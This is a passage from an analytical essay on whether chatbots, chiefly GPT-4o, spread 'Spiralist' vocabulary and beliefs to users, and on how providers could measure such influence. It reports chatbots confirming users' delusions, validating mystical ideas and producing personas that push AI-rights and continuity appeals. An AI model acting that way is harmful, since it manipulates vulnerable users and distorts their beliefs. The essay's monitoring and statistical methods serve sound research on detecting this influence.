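The resemblance to Claude's self-play is the weakest part of the argument. Most of the users were talking to a model from OpenAI, not Anthropic. CivAI illustrates the similarity with a Claude message framed by spiral emoji, but by Anthropic's counts, nearly all of the spirals came from one conversation. Cosmic unity and gratitude were much more typical themes. Recursion, AI rights and the pain of forgetting are central to Spiralism, but Anthropic did not report them among the themes of the bliss state.

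The better comparison would be GPT-4o talking to itself. The informal runs between fresh copies of it mostly ended in bullet points about technology. According to Ko and Geiping, the smaller GPT-4o mini escalated agreement into loops of mutual validation, while Claude Opus moved towards symbolic reflection. A tendency to validate could certainly help a user's mystical idea grow, but it wouldn't supply the spiral imagery.

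*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results for newer models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which come from four different companies, all moved into a spiritual or symbolic phase before the halfway point of their self-play conversations and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano, the only OpenAI model in the list, mostly did not. These results depend on a Claude model that judged the conversations and had to assign each to one of six phases, the last two of which counted as bliss. That may be why Sonnet 4.5 reached bliss here, even though Anthropic found no bliss endings from the 4.5 generation onwards.

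Models released in 2026 may also have trained on Spiralist posts from 2025. Lopez avoided this problem by using Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ends in August 2024. TechRepublic reports that she managed to induce Spiralism-like behaviour in it. A model evidently doesn't need training on Spiralist posts to produce something similar, but the word "induce" leaves open how much of the content came from her prompts.

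She has also tested GPT-4o, and writes that it needs neither a seed prompt nor "all that much goading" to start on the Spiral, and that its themes and terms are consistent. This is the most direct evidence that the language comes from the model, but it would be stronger with numbers. An experimenter could hold a few hundred long conversations with GPT-4o about consciousness, never mention spirals, recursion or flames, and count how often those words appeared. Repeating the conversations with the version from before 27 March would show whether the update made a difference. Now that the model is no longer available, probably only OpenAI could do this.

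### How many independent users?

Most users could have picked up the vocabulary from each other, even if GPT-4o first supplied it. Lopez, however, thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases. Her evidence is that users were upset to find what they thought were their own insights on other people's pages, and assumed somebody had leaked or stolen them. She also found that many of the subreddits had about ten subscribers and only one person who posted. The users seemed absorbed in their own AI and not very interested in anybody else's.

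A person who complains of theft doesn't remember copying, but may have copied anyway, since people often forget where they met an idea and reading a forum leaves no trace. Other users were clearly in touch with each other. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes Rolling Stone's finding that many were "working in tandem" to spread their message on Reddit and Discord. Lopez was less certain in the comments than in the post, and wrote that it was hard to tell whether the themes were spreading from person to person.

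Seed prompts are the most obvious route. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half produced this kind of persona. In the few full transcripts she had found by September 2025, the user had often started with a seed, but in March 2026 she wrote that the behaviour usually seemed to begin without one. Reddit posts rarely include the beginning of the conversation, so a case may look spontaneous only because the post leaves out the seed.

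However, a shared seed doesn't show where the words came from. One commenter compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold but pass on hardly any information, because the other proteins could already fold that way. If a seed contains only "remember who you are" and the chatbot's reply mentions flames and spirals, the vocabulary came from the model, but if the seed already mentions them, the model may just be repeating it. Somebody could check this by comparing each seed with its reply to see which words are new.

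The shared language may also have had a common source outside the forums. In early 2025 Robert Edward Grant, an entrepreneur and mystic, told his roughly 700,000 Instagram followers about The Architect, a version of ChatGPT customised with his writings on sacred geometry and ancient civilisations. The psychiatrist Thomas Pollak reports in *Spiralware* that anybody with a ChatGPT account could use it for free, and that it told people about their past lives in thoroughly spiral-like language. Pollak doesn't claim that Spiralism started there, but two strangers who had both used The Architect could end up with the same phrases because of Grant's instructions, regardless of what the underlying model tended to produce.

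Statisticians have a standard way of working out how much contact of this kind weakens the evidence. The within-forum correlation, *ρ*, measures how much more alike two members of one forum are than two people from different forums. It is 0 if membership makes no difference and 1 if all members of a forum are identical. For *n* accounts in forums of *m* members each:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

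Suppose a sample has 200 accounts, 50 from each of four forums, with a correlation of 0.2 between accounts in the same forum. Dividing 200 by 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8, gives about 19, so the sample provides about as much information as 19 people with no connection to each other. If 60% of the accounts wrote about the Flame, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way, compared with 7 for 200 independent accounts.

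Collecting more accounts from the same forums hardly helps. Two thousand accounts in those four forums would still count as only about 20 independent accounts, whereas 200 accounts in 20 forums of ten would count as about 71. The formula also assumes that the forums are separate, but Lopez's users posted the same introductions across many subreddits, so the real number could be lower than the formula gives. Nobody has measured the correlation for Spiralist forums.

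The formula corrects only the margin of error. Members of a forum may be alike because they copy each other, read the same seed, or were similar people whom the forum attracted. To establish independence, a researcher would need users whose chat logs contained the themes before those users had any contact with a forum, a seed or somebody else's persona. Such users were easier to find in April 2025 than they are now, after Lopez's post and the press coverage.

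### Who gets into the sample

Lopez was looking for a pattern with "a very characteristic flavor", and she says the alchemical triangles are a good sign of a Spiral Persona. Anyone who identifies cases by their vocabulary will find that the cases share a vocabulary. Suppose 1,000 people believe their chatbot is conscious, and 100 of them write about spirals while the other 900 write about angels, gardens or quantum physics. A search for spirals would find the 100 and miss the other themes. It would be fairer to sample everyone who says, in whatever words, that their chatbot has woken up, and then count how many mention spirals.

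The spiral is also a very old and popular symbol. Pollak traces it from the carved stones of Newgrange in Ireland, which are older than the pyramids at Giza, through Carl Jung's account of psychological growth, to the spinning discs that represent hypnosis in films. People could choose a spiral to represent returning to the same place changed without a chatbot suggesting it. The triangle for fire and the title "Flamebearer" are less obvious choices, so they are better evidence of a chatbot's influence.

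Many of these users were already interested in mysticism or pseudoscience, which Lopez lists among the strongest predictors, along with psychedelics, heavy cannabis use, mental illness and brain injury. She had no comparison group, so "predictors" is too strong a word. If 40% of her cases were interested in mysticism, that would suggest a link if the figure for other people who post about chatbots were 10%, but not if it were also 40%.

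Chatbots certainly follow such interests. Lopez thought that a few personas that opposed Spiralism were mirroring their users. One commenter pasted text from a program that generates New Age nonsense into two models, Qwen3 and OpenAI's o3, and both replied with more mysticism. When the commenter used two occult books scrambled word by word, none of the models did so. The test was casual, but it suggests that mystical input has to make some sense before models respond with mysticism.

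Lopez, however, says that the users included successful developers and people who used to sneer at AI. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) describes Micky Small, a screenwriter who was using ChatGPT to work on scripts when "something changed in the spring of 2025". She spent two months in what the article calls an AI rabbit hole. Cases like hers, where the person started using the chatbot for something else, are the ones to look for, though a single case chosen by a journalist can't show how common they are.

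### Words in posts and beliefs in people

According to Lopez, chatbots wrote most posts from May 2025 onwards and nearly all of them by July, so their talk of spirals is not in the users' own words. One user joked, in a comment quoted by CivAI, "We are being used as copy and paste bots". Counting "recursion" in these forums therefore measures what models write and people choose to publish. The short preambles that users write themselves would be better evidence of uptake than the manifestos, and speech would be better still. Pollak recommends This Artificial Life, a podcast in which Ryan Manning, who had such an episode himself, interviews people from these communities. As far as the published accounts show, nobody has yet analysed how these people talk.

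The evidence about belief is better here than for "delve", because these people said what they believed and acted on it. They ran websites for their personas and grieved when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Some later publicly retracted what they had said. One user who had posted many claims apologised for them, writing that "none of them were accurate". Another thought for six months that ChatGPT might be conscious, but gave up the idea after Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged it, much as Gemini helped to change Allan Brooks's mind.

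Reddit also keeps old posts, which allows a rough comparison of earlier and later ones. Lopez saw people's earlier interests give way to posts about their AI within weeks. This shows that their topics changed, but not what they had thought about AI consciousness beforehand. Roughly 30% of the accounts were new, so they had no earlier posts to compare.

One commenter's story suggests that conversations with AI influenced them, but it is very weak evidence that strangers arrive at the same themes separately. From April to late June 2025, this person was in an altered state and believed that an AI was connected directly to their brain. They list the usual words, including "Spiral", "Lattice", "Resonance" and "Recursion". The conversations probably contributed a lot to both the belief and the vocabulary. But the commenter had started them because they had heard of other people's personas and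 wanted to study them. They passed transcripts from one model to another, and had the AI condense itself into a "personality sigil" that recreated it in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. They also wrote the list of words underneath Lopez's post, which had already mentioned the Spiral, recursion and glyphs.

Interviews could supply details that posts leave out, such as when someone first met the word "recursion", whether they used a seed, what they had read, and what they believed the year before. Asking them to explain the Spiral in their own words, without a chatbot, would test both uptake and belief. The answers would need checking against chat logs, like those Moore and colleagues obtained from 19 people, because few people can remember where they first heard a word.

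Yang and colleagues found their nine interviewees through an online community of people who had been through such episodes. This also matters, because members of a community learn to tell their stories in similar ways. Pollak notes that people who have come out of these episodes now speak, almost fondly, of "going down the spiral", though they no longer hold the belief.

### What is spreading?

Lopez compares the relationship between a user and a Spiral Persona to symbiosis, and calls it parasitism when it harms the user. In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas argues that the parasite is a pattern of text that reproduces and can persist in both models and people. The persona is a symptom of that pattern, as a cough is a symptom of a virus. On this view, a persona's apparent goals say little about how the pattern will behave, because a persona may seem entirely kind and still belong to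 a pattern that spreads by exploiting people.

Douglas therefore predicts that features that help the pattern spread, such as appeals for continuity, campaigns for AI rights and the sharing of seeds, will last. He expects decoration such as spirals and alchemical symbols to drift or give way to something else, perhaps get-rich-quick language. If he is right, someone who tracked the phenomenon by its spirals would think it was fading when only its vocabulary had changed.

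Douglas also expected distinct variants to appear within about a year, each suited to one way of spreading. He said that continued uniformity in late 2026 would count against him, as would personas that used several routes at once. Lopez's early cases did use several routes, since most projects combined several forms and the decoded plan covered three websites. Pollak's 2026 survey finds plenty of variety, including apps that offer a "higher self" and chatbots that imitate famous gurus. But companies designed those products to sell, so they provide little evidence about whether patterns of text evolve by themselves. Nobody seems to have done the comparison that Douglas proposed.

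He points out several ways the analogy could fail. Texts can mix far more freely than genes, language models can reason about what works, and companies replace the models every few months. People also control the environment, which is not usually the case in evolution.

A commenter on Lopez's post made a more basic objection, comparing her account to a description of Christianity as a strange kind of text that infects people and makes them build large halls in which to read it aloud. That description would leave out why Christians do these things, which is that they believe the text is true. Similarly, someone who thought a conscious being was trapped in a chatbot and needed their help would naturally post its manifesto. Lopez replied that something can be a parasite even if its host has good motives, and that many users were also enjoying an inflated sense of their own importance. Others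 thought she had the direction of influence backwards, and that the chatbot was amplifying what users brought to it. She conceded to another critic that she had probably overstated how many cases were harmful, and edited the post.

The commenter's point about belief changes how the recurring phrases should be interpreted. With "delve", the worry is that people pick up a model's words first and its opinions later. Spiralists seem to become convinced first that the AI is conscious, then publish what it writes because of that belief. If so, the phrases are a fairly good sign that a person holds the belief, but they didn't cause it, and someone who holds the same belief but never posts would leave no phrases to find.

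Publishing the phrases may affect later models too. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) suggests that online discussion of AI, which is plentiful and often extreme, matters partly because the next generation of models may train on it. The paper adds that this discussion can make AI consciousness seem more plausible to people who have never used a chatbot. Lopez wants developers to remove Spiralist writing from their training data. Unless they do, a future model that mentions the Spiral unprompted may have learned it from posts written in 2025.

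## Monitoring a whole user population

Forum posts leave out everyone who talks to a chatbot and never posts about it. The company that runs the chatbot also has those people's conversations. In principle, it could find out how many users heard about the Spiral from the model, how many brought it up themselves, and how many kept using the word afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published analyses of very large numbers of conversations, but neither set out to answer these questions.

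### Grouping conversations by meaning

Anthropic's tool for monitoring a whole user population is Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for. Clio then groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts normally see the groups and not the conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

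To test Clio, the team generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real chats are probably messier. To protect privacy, the models leave out identifying details, and Clio drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) still treats such summaries as a possible source of leaks.

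Clio is poorly suited to tracking a phrase across conversations. If a model says "substrate" to one user about aquariums and to another about databases, the two conversations go into different groups, and the shared word probably won't appear in either summary. Clio is better at finding an idea that recurs in different words. It helped Anthropic find networks of accounts abusing the service, some of which wrote in formats a simple text search would have missed.

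### Looking for distorted beliefs

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for conversations that might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. They took 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out the irrelevant ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233.

The potential for distorting the user's view of reality was severe in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140, usually because Claude had confirmed a delusion or made something up. About 720 conversations (0.048% of the total) contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as writing "you've opened my eyes" or acting on a conspiracy theory.

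The second figure is more relevant to steering because it concerns what users believed, but it is less reliable. To check the severity ratings, the team compared Opus 4.5's ratings with those of one person, who rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The team deliberately included many severe cases, so the test provides little evidence of how often the system wrongly flags an ordinary conversation. If it did so once in 2,600 conversations, half of the flagged 0.076% would be errors, and a test on 50 conversations can't detect an error rate that low.

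For adopted beliefs, the team adjusted the instructions until the model's labels matched their own on a handful of examples. They argue that an error-prone classifier would have produced many obvious false alarms while they were searching for those examples. This is somewhat reassuring, but the model checked for adopted beliefs only in conversations already rated moderate or severe. Roughly 7,200 conversations had that rating for reality distortion, so wrongly flagging 5% of them would account for half of the 720. The model must also have missed some cases, since people can adopt a belief without telling the chatbot.

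Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell what a user had believed a week earlier or whether the user repeated an idea in another chat.

They didn't count phrases either, but an obvious candidate for a marker in their summaries is the word "CONFIRMED", in capitals. It appears in descriptions of Claude's responses to people who thought they were under surveillance, people who thought they were divine, people with invented medical theories and people trying to work out whether somebody loved them. However, a model wrote the summaries, and the quotations in them are illustrative rather than exact, so some of the repetition could come from that model's own wording. Anthropic could check by counting the word in Claude's original replies.

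### OpenAI's 0.07%

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) calculates that 0.07% could be 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, but says that NPR, which produced the article, could not verify the percentage.

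The estimate doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has made ill. Some of the users it counts were surely ill before they used ChatGPT, and OpenAI gives no comparable figure for people who don't use chatbots. The company also warns that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods improve. It reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were appropriate, not whether the software had correctly identified users in trouble.

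OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that when a condition affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The same applies to its own figure of 0.07%. If the software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, errors would account for 0.05 of those 0.07 percentage points. OpenAI gives no error rate for this detection.

None of these three projects tracks whether a phrase passes from the model's replies into users' own writing. OpenAI has counted "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies but reported no such count for what users wrote.

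### Echoes are normal

Counting how often users repeat the model's words would not be enough. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this kind of echo in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. For each of 100 common nouns, the score is:

echo = P(reply contains the noun, given that the message before it did) − P(reply contains the noun)

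In English, ChatGPT's average score for echoing its users was 0.442, while the users' score for echoing ChatGPT was 0.141. Scores in two collections of conversations between people ranged from 0.103 to 0.132, so users seem to echo a chatbot about as much as they echo a person.

A monitor that treats every echoed word as influence will overcount, because some echoes come only from a shared topic. Suppose that 10% of conversations are about dogs, and that every message in those conversations contains "dog". Any reply to a message containing "dog" will then contain it too, so the score is 1 − 0.1, or 0.9, even if neither side has affected the other's vocabulary.

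### A monitor for one phrase

Suppose that after an update, a chatbot starts calling the afternoon slump "second tiredness" and telling people that coffee makes it worse.

The provider should choose the phrase before looking at what users write, by comparing the new version's replies with the old version's. It then measures how often the new version uses "second tiredness" and how often people wrote it before the chatbot existed. Suppose the phrase appears in one reply in 1,000 and people almost never wrote it before.

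Next, the provider removes text that users pasted in. It can match long passages against its own chatbot's earlier replies, but this would miss text from another company's model. Watermarks could help identify some of the pasted text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that uses a secret key to slightly adjust how a model picks each word. Software with the key can detect the resulting pattern.

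*Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a watermarking method based on SynthID-Text for models released after 2 August 2026, with no way to opt out, and has been extending it to older models. The watermark survives light editing but not a complete rewrite. It also needs a reasonable amount of text (*Watermarking*, 2026), so it won't reveal that somebody pasted a single sentence.

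The provider then applies the first-use test and leaves out anyone who typed "second tiredness" before the chatbot did. This requires each user's complete history, which the provider may not have. Deleting old chats protects users, but it also removes the evidence of who used the phrase first. Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for only a limited time, so for their historical analysis Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or down.

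Now the provider can compare people who encountered the phrase with people who didn't. Suppose each group has 500,000 users, and over the next month 900 people in the first group and 100 in the second use "second tiredness" in a new conversation. The difference is 800 people, or 0.16% of those exposed. But the chatbot will have said the phrase mostly to people who complained of being tired, and those people are also more likely to think of it themselves or read it elsewhere. Comparing users who discussed similar subjects would help, though it can't remove every difference between the groups.

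The provider needs to measure belief separately from use of the phrase. It could ask a random sample of both groups, before and after the update, whether coffee after lunch makes people more tired. The question shouldn't contain the phrase, and the sample should include people who never typed it.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) shows that surveys of this kind are feasible. It measured people's views on policy questions before and after 4,088 conversations with models. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers moved up or down by an average of 0.94 points for one set of questions and 1.30 for the other. Moves in opposite directions don't cancel out in these averages, so they would be above zero even if people had just answered a little differently the second time. To detect steering, a provider would need the average net change, both for people who discussed the topic with the chatbot and for people who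 talked to it about something else.

### Updates as natural experiments

Comparing users is the weakest part of this monitor, because what people talk about affects whether they encounter the phrase. An update changes what the model says for reasons unrelated to any particular user. If some users get the update before others, the provider can compare the two groups until everyone has it.

Suppose a company updates its chatbot in Canada in March and in Australia in May. Between February and April, use of "second tiredness" in text that users typed themselves rises from 10 to 16 per million words in Canada and from 11 to 13 in Australia. Subtracting the Australian increase from the Canadian one gives an estimated effect of 4 per million. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the update, use of the phrase would have risen by the same amount in both countries. The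 company can partly check this assumption in May, when use in Australia should start to catch up.

The petition website Change.org introduced an AI writing tool region by region, and *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this staggered rollout to study the tool's effects. The petitions changed, but people could write them with the tool, so the change doesn't show that they adopted the AI's language in their own writing.

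An update that reaches everybody at once is much less useful. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied 837,989 WildChat conversations around the dates when the site switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, kept those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured their variety. On their main measure, variety began to decline faster at all three switches they could test.

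Other measures gave mixed results, especially for the last GPT-3.5 switch. When the team followed the most active 1% of users, variety fell on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. No comparable group of users kept the old version longer, so anything else that changed at about the same time could be responsible. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

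Something else has usually changed as well. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) includes a calendar of changes to OpenAI's products, which lists new models or features on three dates in April 2025 and the retirement of an old model on a fourth. Updates also prompt discussion. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) found that posts about model changes jumped in Reddit communities for people with AI companions when GPT-5 came out. A phrase could spread because people were complaining about the new model, including among people who had never used it.

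*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users after launching GPT-5. This accidentally created uneven exposure, since different people were using different models for a while. But the users who went back to GPT-4o were probably the most attached to it, so any difference later found in their beliefs could have existed beforehand.

Even a clear change in a trend can be hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that potentially distorting conversations became more common, particularly after May 2025, around when Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were released. But the increase took several months, whereas a new model should have had much of its effect immediately. The people who gave feedback may also have changed.

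### Ten false alarms for every four discoveries

A company that doesn't want to choose phrases in advance could test every phrase its model uses unusually often and see which ones users pick up. Suppose it tests 10,000 phrases, and users have picked up five of them from the model. The test has 80% power, meaning it detects 80% of real effects, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The company will find about four of the five real cases. It will also flag 0.1% of the other 9,995 phrases, or about ten, so only about four of the 14 phrases on its list will be real cases. With the 5% false-positive rate that researchers commonly use, it would flag about 500 harmless phrases.

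This problem already affects small studies. *Mind the Style* (2026) compared a chatbot's vocabulary with its users' in many categories. Among people who talked to a friendly version, the correlation between their use of work-related words and the chatbot's was 0.157, which would normally count as statistically significant but did not after a correction for the number of comparisons.

The simplest remedy is to test the 14 flagged phrases again on different users. About three of the four real ones should pass, and almost certainly none of the ten false ones will. Choosing phrases in advance also helps. If the company can narrow the list to 20 phrases that include the five real ones, it will still find about four, and the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.015.

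Neither remedy works against errors that aren't due to chance. If "second tiredness" is also the title of a popular song, the phrase will pass every test the company runs unless the comparison group has heard the song too.

### Randomly varying harmless words

A provider could avoid most of these problems by choosing the words itself, as Yakura's team did with "mug" and "cup". It would recruit consenting users and randomly assign each user one word from each of several pairs, such as "sofa" or "couch". The chatbot would use the assigned words with that user for a few months. Researchers would then look at what the participants wrote or said without the chatbot.

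As in the laboratory, random assignment would rule out a song or a news story as the explanation for a difference between the groups. If participants copied each other's words, the groups would become more alike, so the difference would tend to understate the chatbot's influence.

The effect in everyday writing might be small, so the study would need a lot of people. To detect a difference of *d* between two groups, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, each group needs approximately:

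*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the share of people who would use the word anyway, and each person supplies one choice. If *p* is 50%, detecting a difference of 35 percentage points, like the one in the laboratory, takes about 32 people per group. Detecting a difference of one point takes about 39,000 per group. Few academic teams could recruit that many people, but a large provider could.

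Small changes in wording needn't make the answers worse. *Watermarking* cites a test of SynthID-Text on about 20 million live Gemini responses, which found that user feedback was not significantly worse. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) tried the method on two open models and found that the watermark altered the prose no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed did. But existing watermarks can't serve as this experiment, because the words they favour depend on the preceding few words, so no user would see "sofa" consistently.

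Outsiders could run a smaller version. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's output, and participants could install one that swaps the synonyms. But the extension would have to read their chats, and it wouldn't work in a phone app.

The experiment raises ethical problems even when the words are trivial. Its purpose is to change how people speak without their noticing, and telling them which words to watch for would spoil it. Participants could agree in advance to unspecified changes in wording and get the full list at the end. Their friends and colleagues, who might pick up the words from them, would not have agreed to anything. The provider would also have to avoid changing words where precision matters, as in medical or legal advice.

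Privacy is a bigger problem. Researchers would need participants' emails, messages or recorded conversations, which also contain other people's words. The assigned words could also identify people. Twenty word pairs give 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, so a provider that gave every participant a different combination could potentially recognise the author of an anonymous post. It would be safer to use a handful of combinations, each shared by thousands of people, and to have an outside team analyse the writing.

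This experiment could establish the first three of the four links, but saying "sofa" reveals nothing about a person's beliefs. Exposing users to different political opinions in the same way would be much harder to justify. A provider that is already choosing between two versions of a model could assign them at random to consenting users and survey those users' opinions before and after. The provider would then measure influence that one of the versions was going to have anyway.

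### When the marker disappears

Monitoring takes time, and markers tend not to last. Once a phrase becomes well known, developers remove it and users start avoiding it, as podcasters may have done with "delve". The goblin investigation also gave OpenAI new tools for finding and fixing such habits in its models, so future markers may disappear sooner.

Removing the phrase doesn't necessarily remove the influence. Suppose users complain about "second tiredness" and the company trains the model to stop saying it. The model still tells people that afternoon coffee makes them more tired, but now calls this tiredness "the 3 p.m. dip", as millions of people already do. The count of "second tiredness" falls to nearly zero, which the company might report as an improvement, but just as many users come to believe the claim about coffee.

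An outside auditor could delay this by keeping the list of markers secret, even from the developers, and publishing it after the study. A developer might still remove a phrase for its own reasons, so the auditor would need several markers and a record of each model version's habits. Clio might also help once a phrase is gone, because it could group conversations about coffee and tiredness whatever the model called the slump.

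A phrase can also be informative after the model stops using it. If people go on saying "second tiredness" months later, it has become their own habit or they are getting it from each other. But to find out whether they still believe the claim about coffee, the company would have to keep asking them.
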